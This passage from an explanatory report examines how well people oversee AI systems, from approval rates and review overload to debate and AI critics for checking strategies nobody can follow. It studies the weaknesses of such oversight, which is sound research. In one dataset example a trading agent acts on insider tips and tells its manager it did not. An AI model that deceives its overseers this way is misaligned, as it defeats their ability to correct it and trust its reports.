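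The generic AI still influenced whom the professionals chose. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. In signal detection terms, their problem was sensitivity. They gave good and bad advice the same weight, so telling them to trust the AI less would have led them to override the fair system too. The generic system was also slightly better at predicting performance, which gave people working for a bonus a reason to follow it. In later interviews, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

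Radiologists can also underuse AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which showing radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew from the image. Researchers writing in *The Parliament Magazine* report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds with the algorithm. The same article mentions British child welfare experts who did correct an algorithm's errors.

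In all these experiments, people often failed to adjust how much they relied on the advice according to whether it was right. This does not mean that people generally defer to machines. How far they defer seems to depend on the task, the interface and what they stand to lose.

### What a 95% agreement rate can mean

Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. Officers can raise the score but not lower it. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the system's score in 95% of cases. Critics often cite this figure as proof that the police defer to the system.

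It could be, but very good supervision would produce the same figure. Suppose the score is too low in 5% of cases. Officers who study every file and raise exactly those scores will agree with the system 95% of the time. If the score is instead too low in 20% of cases, officers who agree 95% of the time can have corrected at most a quarter of the errors, and far fewer if they raised scores at random. The rule against lowering a score also raises agreement, because an officer who thinks a score is too high has to keep it.

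An auditor would need to know whether the officers made their changes in the cases the system got wrong. That is hard to find out here because the police protect women with high scores more closely, so a woman who comes to no harm may have been safe all along or may have been safe because of the protection. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the same problem with many oversight decisions.

The approval rate for AI agents' permission requests is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Code by default asks its user before it runs a command or edits a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to a March 2026 post by Anthropic's engineers about a new mode that lets software make some of the decisions. The engineers describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is plausible, but most requests from a competent agent are presumably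 harmless, so a user who read every one might approve just as many.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* offered better evidence of how users' behaviour changes with experience. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had stopped acting as gates and become switches. It is unclear from these figures whether they catch more bad actions this way.

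### When output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it merges. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

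The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. More developers were also contributing, so the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of human reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

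The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but the number of approvals without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of close attention to give, however many pull requests they received.

This happened because reviewers had more code of every kind than they could read, not because of automation bias in the usual sense, which would have meant approving code because it came from an AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were no less likely to get a human review, and attracted about 9% more comments after the goal was set.

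The effect on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call "essentially flat", though the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. If thinner review had let through many more serious bugs, reverts should have gone up. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught them, or perhaps the silent approvals had never caught much. Revert rates also don't capture undiscovered security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain, and He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

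Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that work on AI. Pull requests with traces of AI had a human review rate about 8 percentage points lower than the rest, whose rate stayed near 80%. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Among contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. This group was already atypical in early 2024, before agents were in use, when colleagues reviewed only about half of its pull requests.

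Time pressure also changes how people review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for borderline cases or for places where the AI was likely to be too generous. The benefits officer also has to choose between checking every file and checking a selection, and she must sign for the files she skips.

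### Losing the skill that review depends on

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator the rest, plus the job of watching the machine. But operators need practice to be able to step in, and automation reduces that practice. An operator who once ran the plant by hand may be a beginner again by the time she has to take over. She is also most likely to have to do so when something unusual has happened, so she needs more skill than before despite having had less practice. Bainbridge added that people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

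For decades, the evidence on loss of skill came mostly from fields such as aviation. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during the procedure. The study compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

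The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the drop is almost too large for fading skill to explain over such a short period. They may instead have become less attentive when no box appeared on the screen, which they might recover from quickly. The study was observational, so the patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the two periods in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. The centres' workload also changed.

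The result also concerns doctors working alone, and a doctor who always has the AI may find as many adenomas as before. But a supervisor needs independent skill to notice what the machine has missed. Experience partly protected readers in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, and those readers had gained it by reading images themselves. A benefits officer who joins after the AI system is introduced will probably decide few claims from scratch.

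### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is for reviewers to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. This reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), but does not eliminate it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician dropped the correct answer they had just written down. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it doesn't show how many more would have gone wrong without the initial judgement.

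The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with the same order of steps. Experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. That is about 7% of all assessments, but the figure isn't comparable with Chanda and colleagues' 17 in 48, because the 560 include many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-ray images also judged first. After the AI's feedback, their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and rose by 13.4 when it was right.

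Judging first also uses up most of the time that automation was supposed to save, so the benefits agency could ask for it on only a random 50 claims a week. The officer would keep some practice in deciding cases, and her agreement with the system on those 50 would be more informative than her agreement on claims where she saw its answer first, because she couldn't have copied it.

Planted errors work by shifting the reviewer's threshold for reporting an error. Airport security software has for years inserted images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and told the screener afterwards. In Wolfe's laboratory, several attempts to stop people from missing rare targets failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. People kept a better threshold for a while after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

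Two of the officer's 200 refusals are wrong, and she stops 10% of such errors. If the agency adds ten planted wrong refusals and she adjusts her threshold to match, she could stop about 34%, according to the formula. However, the planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the agency plants only wrong dates, she will mainly become good at checking dates. Someone must also make sure that no planted refusal reaches a claimant.

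Some evidence also supports holding reviewers accountable. In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the table, since an accountable reviewer bears some of the consequences of a miss. But it matters what she is accountable for, because an officer who answers for the length of her queue has a reason to approve faster.

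The evidence for capping caseloads is less direct. The results from the software company suggest that a cap would preserve close review, but He and colleagues did not test one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement, but when they did abandon one, their estimates were further off under time pressure. American regulations limit technicians who examine cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours, so a cap is at least workable where a missed error can kill someone. A cap mainly protects sensitivity, and by itself it won't make a reviewer suspicious of a system that is nearly always right. At the benefits agency, two officers with 500 claims each could give every refusal eight minutes and every grant four. The agency would have to pay a second salary, and because it bought the system to save money, that may be more than it expected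 to spend on supervision.

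## Checking a strategy that no human can follow

With a few more minutes, the benefits officer could find a wrong date in a refusal, because she knows what a correct one looks like. Extra time helps less when an AI system proposes something its supervisor doesn't know how to judge. Suppose the agency asks its system for a five-year plan that sets out which claimants to reassess, in what order, and which local offices to close. The plan goes against what experienced staff would do, and nobody at the agency can explain why it should work. It could be better than anything the staff would have thought of, or it could be a mistake.

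### Why a strategy can be hard to follow

The simplest reason a supervisor cannot follow a strategy is that nobody has shown them the reasoning. The provider may treat it as a trade secret, or the system may produce a plan without giving reasons. The provider can solve this by disclosing the reasoning, if that reasoning is what actually led to the plan. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of 84 groups of chess studies, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn that a language model's fluent explanation may be wrong or unrelated to how the model chose its move.

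Sometimes the reasoning is available but too long to check, because even if each step is easy, there may be a million of them. More time or more people can solve this, but only if the decision can wait. A check that would take a team two years doesn't help a supervisor who has to answer by Friday.

A plan may also rest on concepts the supervisor lacks. A first-year medical student cannot follow a cardiologist's reasoning, however slowly she reads it. She needs training, which works if people can learn the concepts and someone can teach them.

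The hardest case is a strategy that has no short explanation. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces by exhaustive calculation. In some of these positions, the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate, and even strong players who look through the sequences cannot make sense of most of the moves, although nothing is hidden from them. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) takes the general idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that, for some things, the shortest description is the thing itself. If a strategy works because of thousands of particulars, a summary short enough to grasp will leave out what makes it work, and disclosure, time and training would not change this.

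Chaitin also proved that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a given set of axioms cannot establish that any particular object lacks a shorter description. Similarly, in practice, when nobody can explain a plan, supervisors usually can't tell whether it has no explanation or people have yet to find one. But the agency can at least first rule out problems that are easier to fix. The agency would waste a year of staff training if the provider had simply not handed over the reasoning.

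### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had learned to avoid this because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. One professional commentator called the move very strange, and his colleague thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, said he had never seen a human play such a move and called it beautiful.

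AlphaGo estimated the probability that a human would play the move at about 1 in 10,000. This estimate came from the part of the program that had learned from human games. The program's search looked further ahead and rated the move above those a human would probably have chosen.

As the game went on, commentators could see how the stone worked with AlphaGo's others to build strength towards the centre, which made up for the territory Lee gained at the side. Professionals have since played such moves more freely. The rule about the fifth line had more exceptions than they had thought, so in this case people lacked a concept and were able to learn it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) still uses move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had.

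AlphaGo won the game, but this is weak evidence that the move was good, since a player can win despite a poor move. The program's own confidence isn't conclusive either, as the fourth game shows. Lee played a surprising move, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake on move 79. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that the program's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70% at that point and fell only around move 87. Anyone relying on that estimate would have learned of the mistake about eight moves late.

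### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be recovered from its neural network. Schut and colleagues searched the network for concepts that human players did not already have, and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

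AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play its search preferred with worse lines from the same search. The network represents each position in these lines as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers represented a concept as a second list, v. Multiplying v and z entry by entry and adding the results must give a higher total along the preferred line than along the worse ones. Of the lists that meet this condition, they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero and so leaves out irrelevant information. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison.

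They then filtered the concepts twice. They gave another AI agent example positions for each concept and kept the concept only if the agent learned to play such positions better. They also tried to rebuild each v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns matched it more closely.

Four grandmasters took part in the human test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, gives the scores.

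| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player went from six correct answers to seven, and the group went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52.

One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour took an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakened Black's king and made a queen sacrifice possible later. After seeing the line, the grandmaster could explain why the pawn's advance helped White. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles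 on this concept before the teaching, and in two of four afterwards.

The study had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the gain may come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. But the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something more familiar, so the scores may understate what they learned. The researchers also discarded concepts they could not teach to another AI agent, so the result shows that people can learn some superhuman strategy, but not how much of it they can learn.

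The conditions were also unusually good, since the learners were among the best players in the world and researchers had extracted the concepts for them. Even so, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in fewer than half of the final puzzles. Schut and colleagues add that the concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them, so it would be difficult to describe one in a report for the agency's managers.

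### Verification and comprehension

A person can verify that an output is correct without comprehending why it is correct. If a program reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the program found them. People also sometimes comprehend an argument without verifying it, as when a reader follows every step but doesn't notice that one of the figures is false.

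AlphaZero's strength is easy to verify. The rules determine who has won, and the program can play thousands of games using very few resources. A long run of wins shows that its way of playing works, even if nobody can explain it.

The agency's five-year plan is much harder to test. Staff may disagree about what would count as success. The results will take years to arrive, and by then the economy and the law will have changed. The agency will never see what a different plan would have done. Piloting the plan in two regions would reveal some problems, but probably not those that appear only when offices close everywhere.

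Armed forces can test parts of a military plan in exercises and simulations, but these rely on guesses about an enemy who is trying to be unpredictable, so only the operation itself fully tests the plan. A laboratory that follows an AI's proposed research direction learns whether it produced results, but not what the rejected directions would have produced.

A system's record on tasks that people can check is some evidence of how well it will perform on tasks they cannot. The evidence is stronger when the tasks are more similar. A thousand correct decisions on individual claims are little evidence that the system can choose the right offices to close.

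Understanding a strategy is useful even after someone has verified it. A chess player who copies AlphaZero's first move without understanding the idea behind it won't know how to continue if the opponent replies unexpectedly. A supervisor who approved a plan because of the system's track record has the same problem when circumstances change, because she doesn't know which changes should make her stop the plan.

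### What a proof checked in Lean guarantees

In mathematics, people can verify an argument that they don't understand. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If the kernel accepts a complete proof that adds no axioms, the statement is proved, unless the kernel has a bug. This holds even if the proof is a million lines long and the system that wrote it is completely unreliable.

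This guarantee covers the statement as written in Lean, which may not be the one the mathematician meant. Lean's natural numbers, for example, do not include negative numbers, so by convention 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula copied carelessly from a textbook may therefore be true in Lean and false in ordinary arithmetic. A statement may also be true only because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. In a research paper, contradictory assumptions like these can be much harder to notice. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may also find a faulty statement easier to prove than the intended one.

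Somebody therefore still has to understand the statement and its definitions. This is usually far less work than understanding the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, while Andrew Wiles's proof took more than a hundred pages. But stating some modern results requires a long chain of definitions, and an error in one of them can change what the result means.

Lean also doesn't establish whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. OpenAI had this problem with an earlier set of ten results from its Astra model. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

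### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most results came from one procedure that used, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

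Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. For these, mathematicians can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. For the other 58%, they have only the written argument, and OpenAI warns that some unformalised results may contain errors. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said about 50% of the results were published without full verification. The 58% and 50% figures may differ because they measure different things.

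The warning proved correct within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen more (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Lean rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, so trying to formalise the argument should have exposed the mistake. According to Fakti, OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, but Infobae cites a Scientific American report that credits outside experts.

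Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that Lean has not checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a Lean proof. He expects mathematicians to need time to accept the results. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted said its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

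This release is hard to understand for several reasons. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families and did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages. Some of the writing is also poor, and one mathematician could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

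Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Knowing how often an attempt to formalise one of the manuscripts exposed an error would also help. Readers could then estimate how many errors remain in the unformalised ones, as long as OpenAI had not formalised the easiest results first.

### Do tools and formal proofs only postpone the problem?

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that better checking tools will not be enough in the long run. They ask how to test AI models once people can no longer keep up with them. In what they call the "post-comprehension regime", people can no longer reliably do at least one of four things: write hard enough questions, confirm a reference answer, judge an answer as a whole, or tell a difficult question from a badly posed one.

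Calculators, search engines and AI assistants let a person check more, but she still has to operate them correctly, interpret their results and trust that they work. Marro and colleagues expect this burden to exceed human capacity as solutions grow longer, whatever the tools. They also see limits to formal proof, because many important tasks are hard to formalise, the formal specification may be wrong, and proof assistants need extensive human guidance for anything difficult. They argue that using an AI to write the formal proof doesn't help, because people would have to trust the AI they meant to test unless the proof was short enough to inspect, in which case it didn't need formalising.

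This last step is wrong for proofs in Lean. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a long formal proof, because Lean's kernel checks it, and the kernel is the same small program however long the proof is. The argument does apply to the formal statement, because if the AI also translated the claim into Lean and nobody can read the translation, people are trusting the AI to have translated it correctly, which the kernel cannot check.

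The premise about human guidance is also becoming weaker. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI reports that its model took about 88 hours to produce its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model also did the formalising for the ten earlier results. These are the company's own accounts, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for Navier–Stokes, says only that someone has "apparently" solved it. Still, the reported times hardly fit the claim that formalising a proof often takes more effort than finding it.

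The other two limits hold up better. The 722 manuscripts show that a well-funded company can publish hundreds of results before it has formalised most of them, though formalising the rest may only take time. The agency's five-year plan could never have a complete formal specification, because people disagree about what the plan should achieve.

Marro and colleagues propose that people check specific claims of error rather than whole answers. Confirming a 50-page proof may be impossible, but a mathematician can check a single line if someone says it contains a wrong sign. Marro and colleagues call such evidence of an error a witness. In their protocol, AI models write questions, answer them and criticise each other's answers. An answer counts as correct for now if no critic produces a witness that survives review.

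They tried this with eight models and 352 mathematics questions. The models gave 1,819 answers to questions that passed a first screening, and the model that wrote the question disputed 618 of them. Other models settled nearly all the disputes unanimously, and only 44 went to people. The resulting ranking of the models agreed well with their results in three mathematics competitions, and it hardly changed when much weaker models replaced the human judges.

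However, a good graduate student could answer many of the questions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the questions are far beyond the judges' understanding. It also gives a measure of how often wrong answers survive criticism. An AI model compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and judged that 160 pairs contradicted each other. If it was right, at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was close to zero when both answers came from the strongest models, but strong models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

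Marro and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to policy analysis. The method would catch some errors in the agency's plan, such as a miscalculated budget or reliance on a statute that Parliament has repealed. But if the plan fails because claimants respond to the office closures in a way nobody foresaw, a critic may not have been able to show at the time that any line of it was wrong.

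### Which tasks allow a check

A supervisor can most safely accept work she doesn't understand if it is reliably checked before it takes effect. If the check comes only afterwards, the damage from errors depends on how long they go unnoticed and whether anyone can undo them. The table sorts some tasks on this basis. The entries are approximate, and a small change to hospital software may be harder to undo than a large change to office software.

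| Task | Can people check the outcome? | How soon? | Can they reverse an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy in practice games of chess | Yes, by results over many games | Hours or days | Yes, by playing again |
| Proof checked in Lean | Yes, if someone confirms that the formal statement is the intended one | Before anyone relies on it | Yes |
| Proof without a formalisation | Usually, through expert review | Months or years | Mostly, though later work may depend on it |
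| Change to a company's software | Partly, through tests and use | Minutes for tests, months for hidden flaws | Usually, but not if private data has leaked |
| Refusal of one benefits claim | Usually, against the file or on appeal | Days to months | Partly, since back payment does not restore a lost home |
| Five-year plan for a benefits agency | Partly, through pilots and later results | Years | Partly, and at high cost |
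| Research direction | Partly, since the rejected directions remain untested | Years | The laboratory can change course but cannot recover the time |
| Military plan | Mostly only by carrying it out | During or after the operation | Often not |

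## Explanations, AI critics and comprehension audits as help for the reviewer

Instead of giving the officer more time, the benefits agency could have the system explain each refusal, or have a second AI look for mistakes in the first one's work. On ordinary claims, this help would have to direct her attention to errors she can already recognise. On the five-year plan, it would have to supply understanding that nobody at the agency has. In both cases, it has to change her answer when the system is wrong. If it only makes her agree more often, her decisions get better when the system is right and worse when it is wrong.

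### When an explanation helps

A useful explanation gives the reviewer something she can check for herself. If the system writes that it refused a claim because the illness began in May, she can check the date against the doctor's letter, but if it writes that the evidence as a whole does not support the claim, she can only decide whether that sounds right.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Explanations led people to follow correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%. People rejected wrong advice only about 38 to 40% of the time, with or without an explanation.

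Some participants also saw two separate assessments from the system, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not these assessments agreed. Participants followed the advice more often when they saw agreement, but seeing disagreement did not change their decisions. Trusting agreement was not foolish, since agreement between sources is often a good sign outside the experiment. It is more worrying that participants were no more careful when they saw the assessments conflict.

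According to research that Mishra and colleagues review, people's reliance on AI depends more on whether they can verify a claim independently than on whether they get an explanation. In one experiment, inconsistencies within an explanation did lower reliance specifically on wrong answers, perhaps because a reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject.

Links to evidence should help for the same reason, but only if people open them. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that few people in earlier studies inspected the sources they were offered. Its own participants found explanations especially helpful when the AI's advice was correct or highly confident. An officer who likes her system's explanations may therefore get little help from them in catching its confident mistakes.

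### AI critics and debate

An AI critic looks for faults in another system's output. Using one makes sense if a flaw is easier to recognise than to find, such as a wrong sign in a long proof.

The mathematics experiment by Marro and colleagues suggests that criticising an answer is also easier than getting it right. They used a stronger model's judgements as a proxy for ground truth. The stronger model agreed with 88 to 96% of each model's critiques, while the share of answers it judged correct ranged from 16 to 99% across the models. Mathematics suits critics, though, because they can usually point to the exact step that fails.

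Critics also report flaws that don't exist. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes included invented problems. The officer would have to investigate each invented problem and might overturn a correct decision because of one.

The AI conference AAAI-26 tried AI reviews of submitted papers alongside human ones. In the survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 46.6% of committee respondents agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would likely have caught. These are opinions, and nobody checked each concern, but they suggest that an AI critic is more useful as an addition to a human reviewer than as a replacement.

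An AI critique can also make human reviewers' judgments more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish an effect, but the mechanism is plausible, since reviewers who work from the same list of faults will tend to miss whatever the list leaves out.

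In the version of debate that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Each system has an incentive to expose the other's false claims. If the true answer is easier to defend, the judge can pick it without being able to work it out alone. Developers could then train systems to win such debates, which would reward honest argument. The method fails if refuting a false claim takes far longer than making it.

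*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters persuade better when they argue for what they believe. This gives true claims an advantage only when those beliefs are true.

Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat having judges answer the question directly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with prior beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it correctly 70.1% of the time with debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

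*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser instead argued for one of the statements, which could be the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

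This evidence supports debate less strongly than the title suggests. The debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so some of its gain could have come from people who lost confidence in a wrong belief and guessed. The single-adviser group started higher, so it had less to gain in this way. After the debate, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

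A weighted vote of several people's judgements worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. An agency that wanted to save money by using a cheaper model as the judge would first have to test that model.

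Debate also seems to work less well as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes earlier research that tested oversight methods in four games. For a given gap, debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Do people still correct the AI that helps them?

If the officer catches some of the system's errors and the system catches some of hers, together they could do better than either alone, provided that the help she gets doesn't stop her from noticing what the system missed. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested whether this happens on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, using 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online.

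Many of the tasks resemble oversight work, such as judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an agent's actions looked suspicious. Other tasks involved factual questions, reasoning puzzles, fairness, or predicting which of two AI replies a user had preferred. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and AI models make mistakes.

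Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. But they often failed on different questions, with only the human answer right on 12.7% and only Sonnet's right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with short rationales, in random order and without showing its confidence in each. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

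| Human accuracy | No help | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | not compared |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | not compared | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans for a household robot | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

People with help did better on questions the model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, but they corrected far fewer of the model's errors, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Out of every 100 questions, people without help correctly answered about 13 that Sonnet got wrong, while people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers correctly answered about 7. Such help makes a supervisor whose job is to catch errors less useful, even if her overall accuracy stays the same.

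In one example, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager about the tips but claimed not to have acted on them directly. The message is labelled as not deceptive in the dataset because it disclosed the tips. All three people without help agreed with that label. All three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers, which included the correct one, called the message deceptive, although they were less confident on average than the first group.

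When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task. Gemini's method had a different weakness, which was that on questions about cultural knowledge it answered 96% of the smaller questions itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

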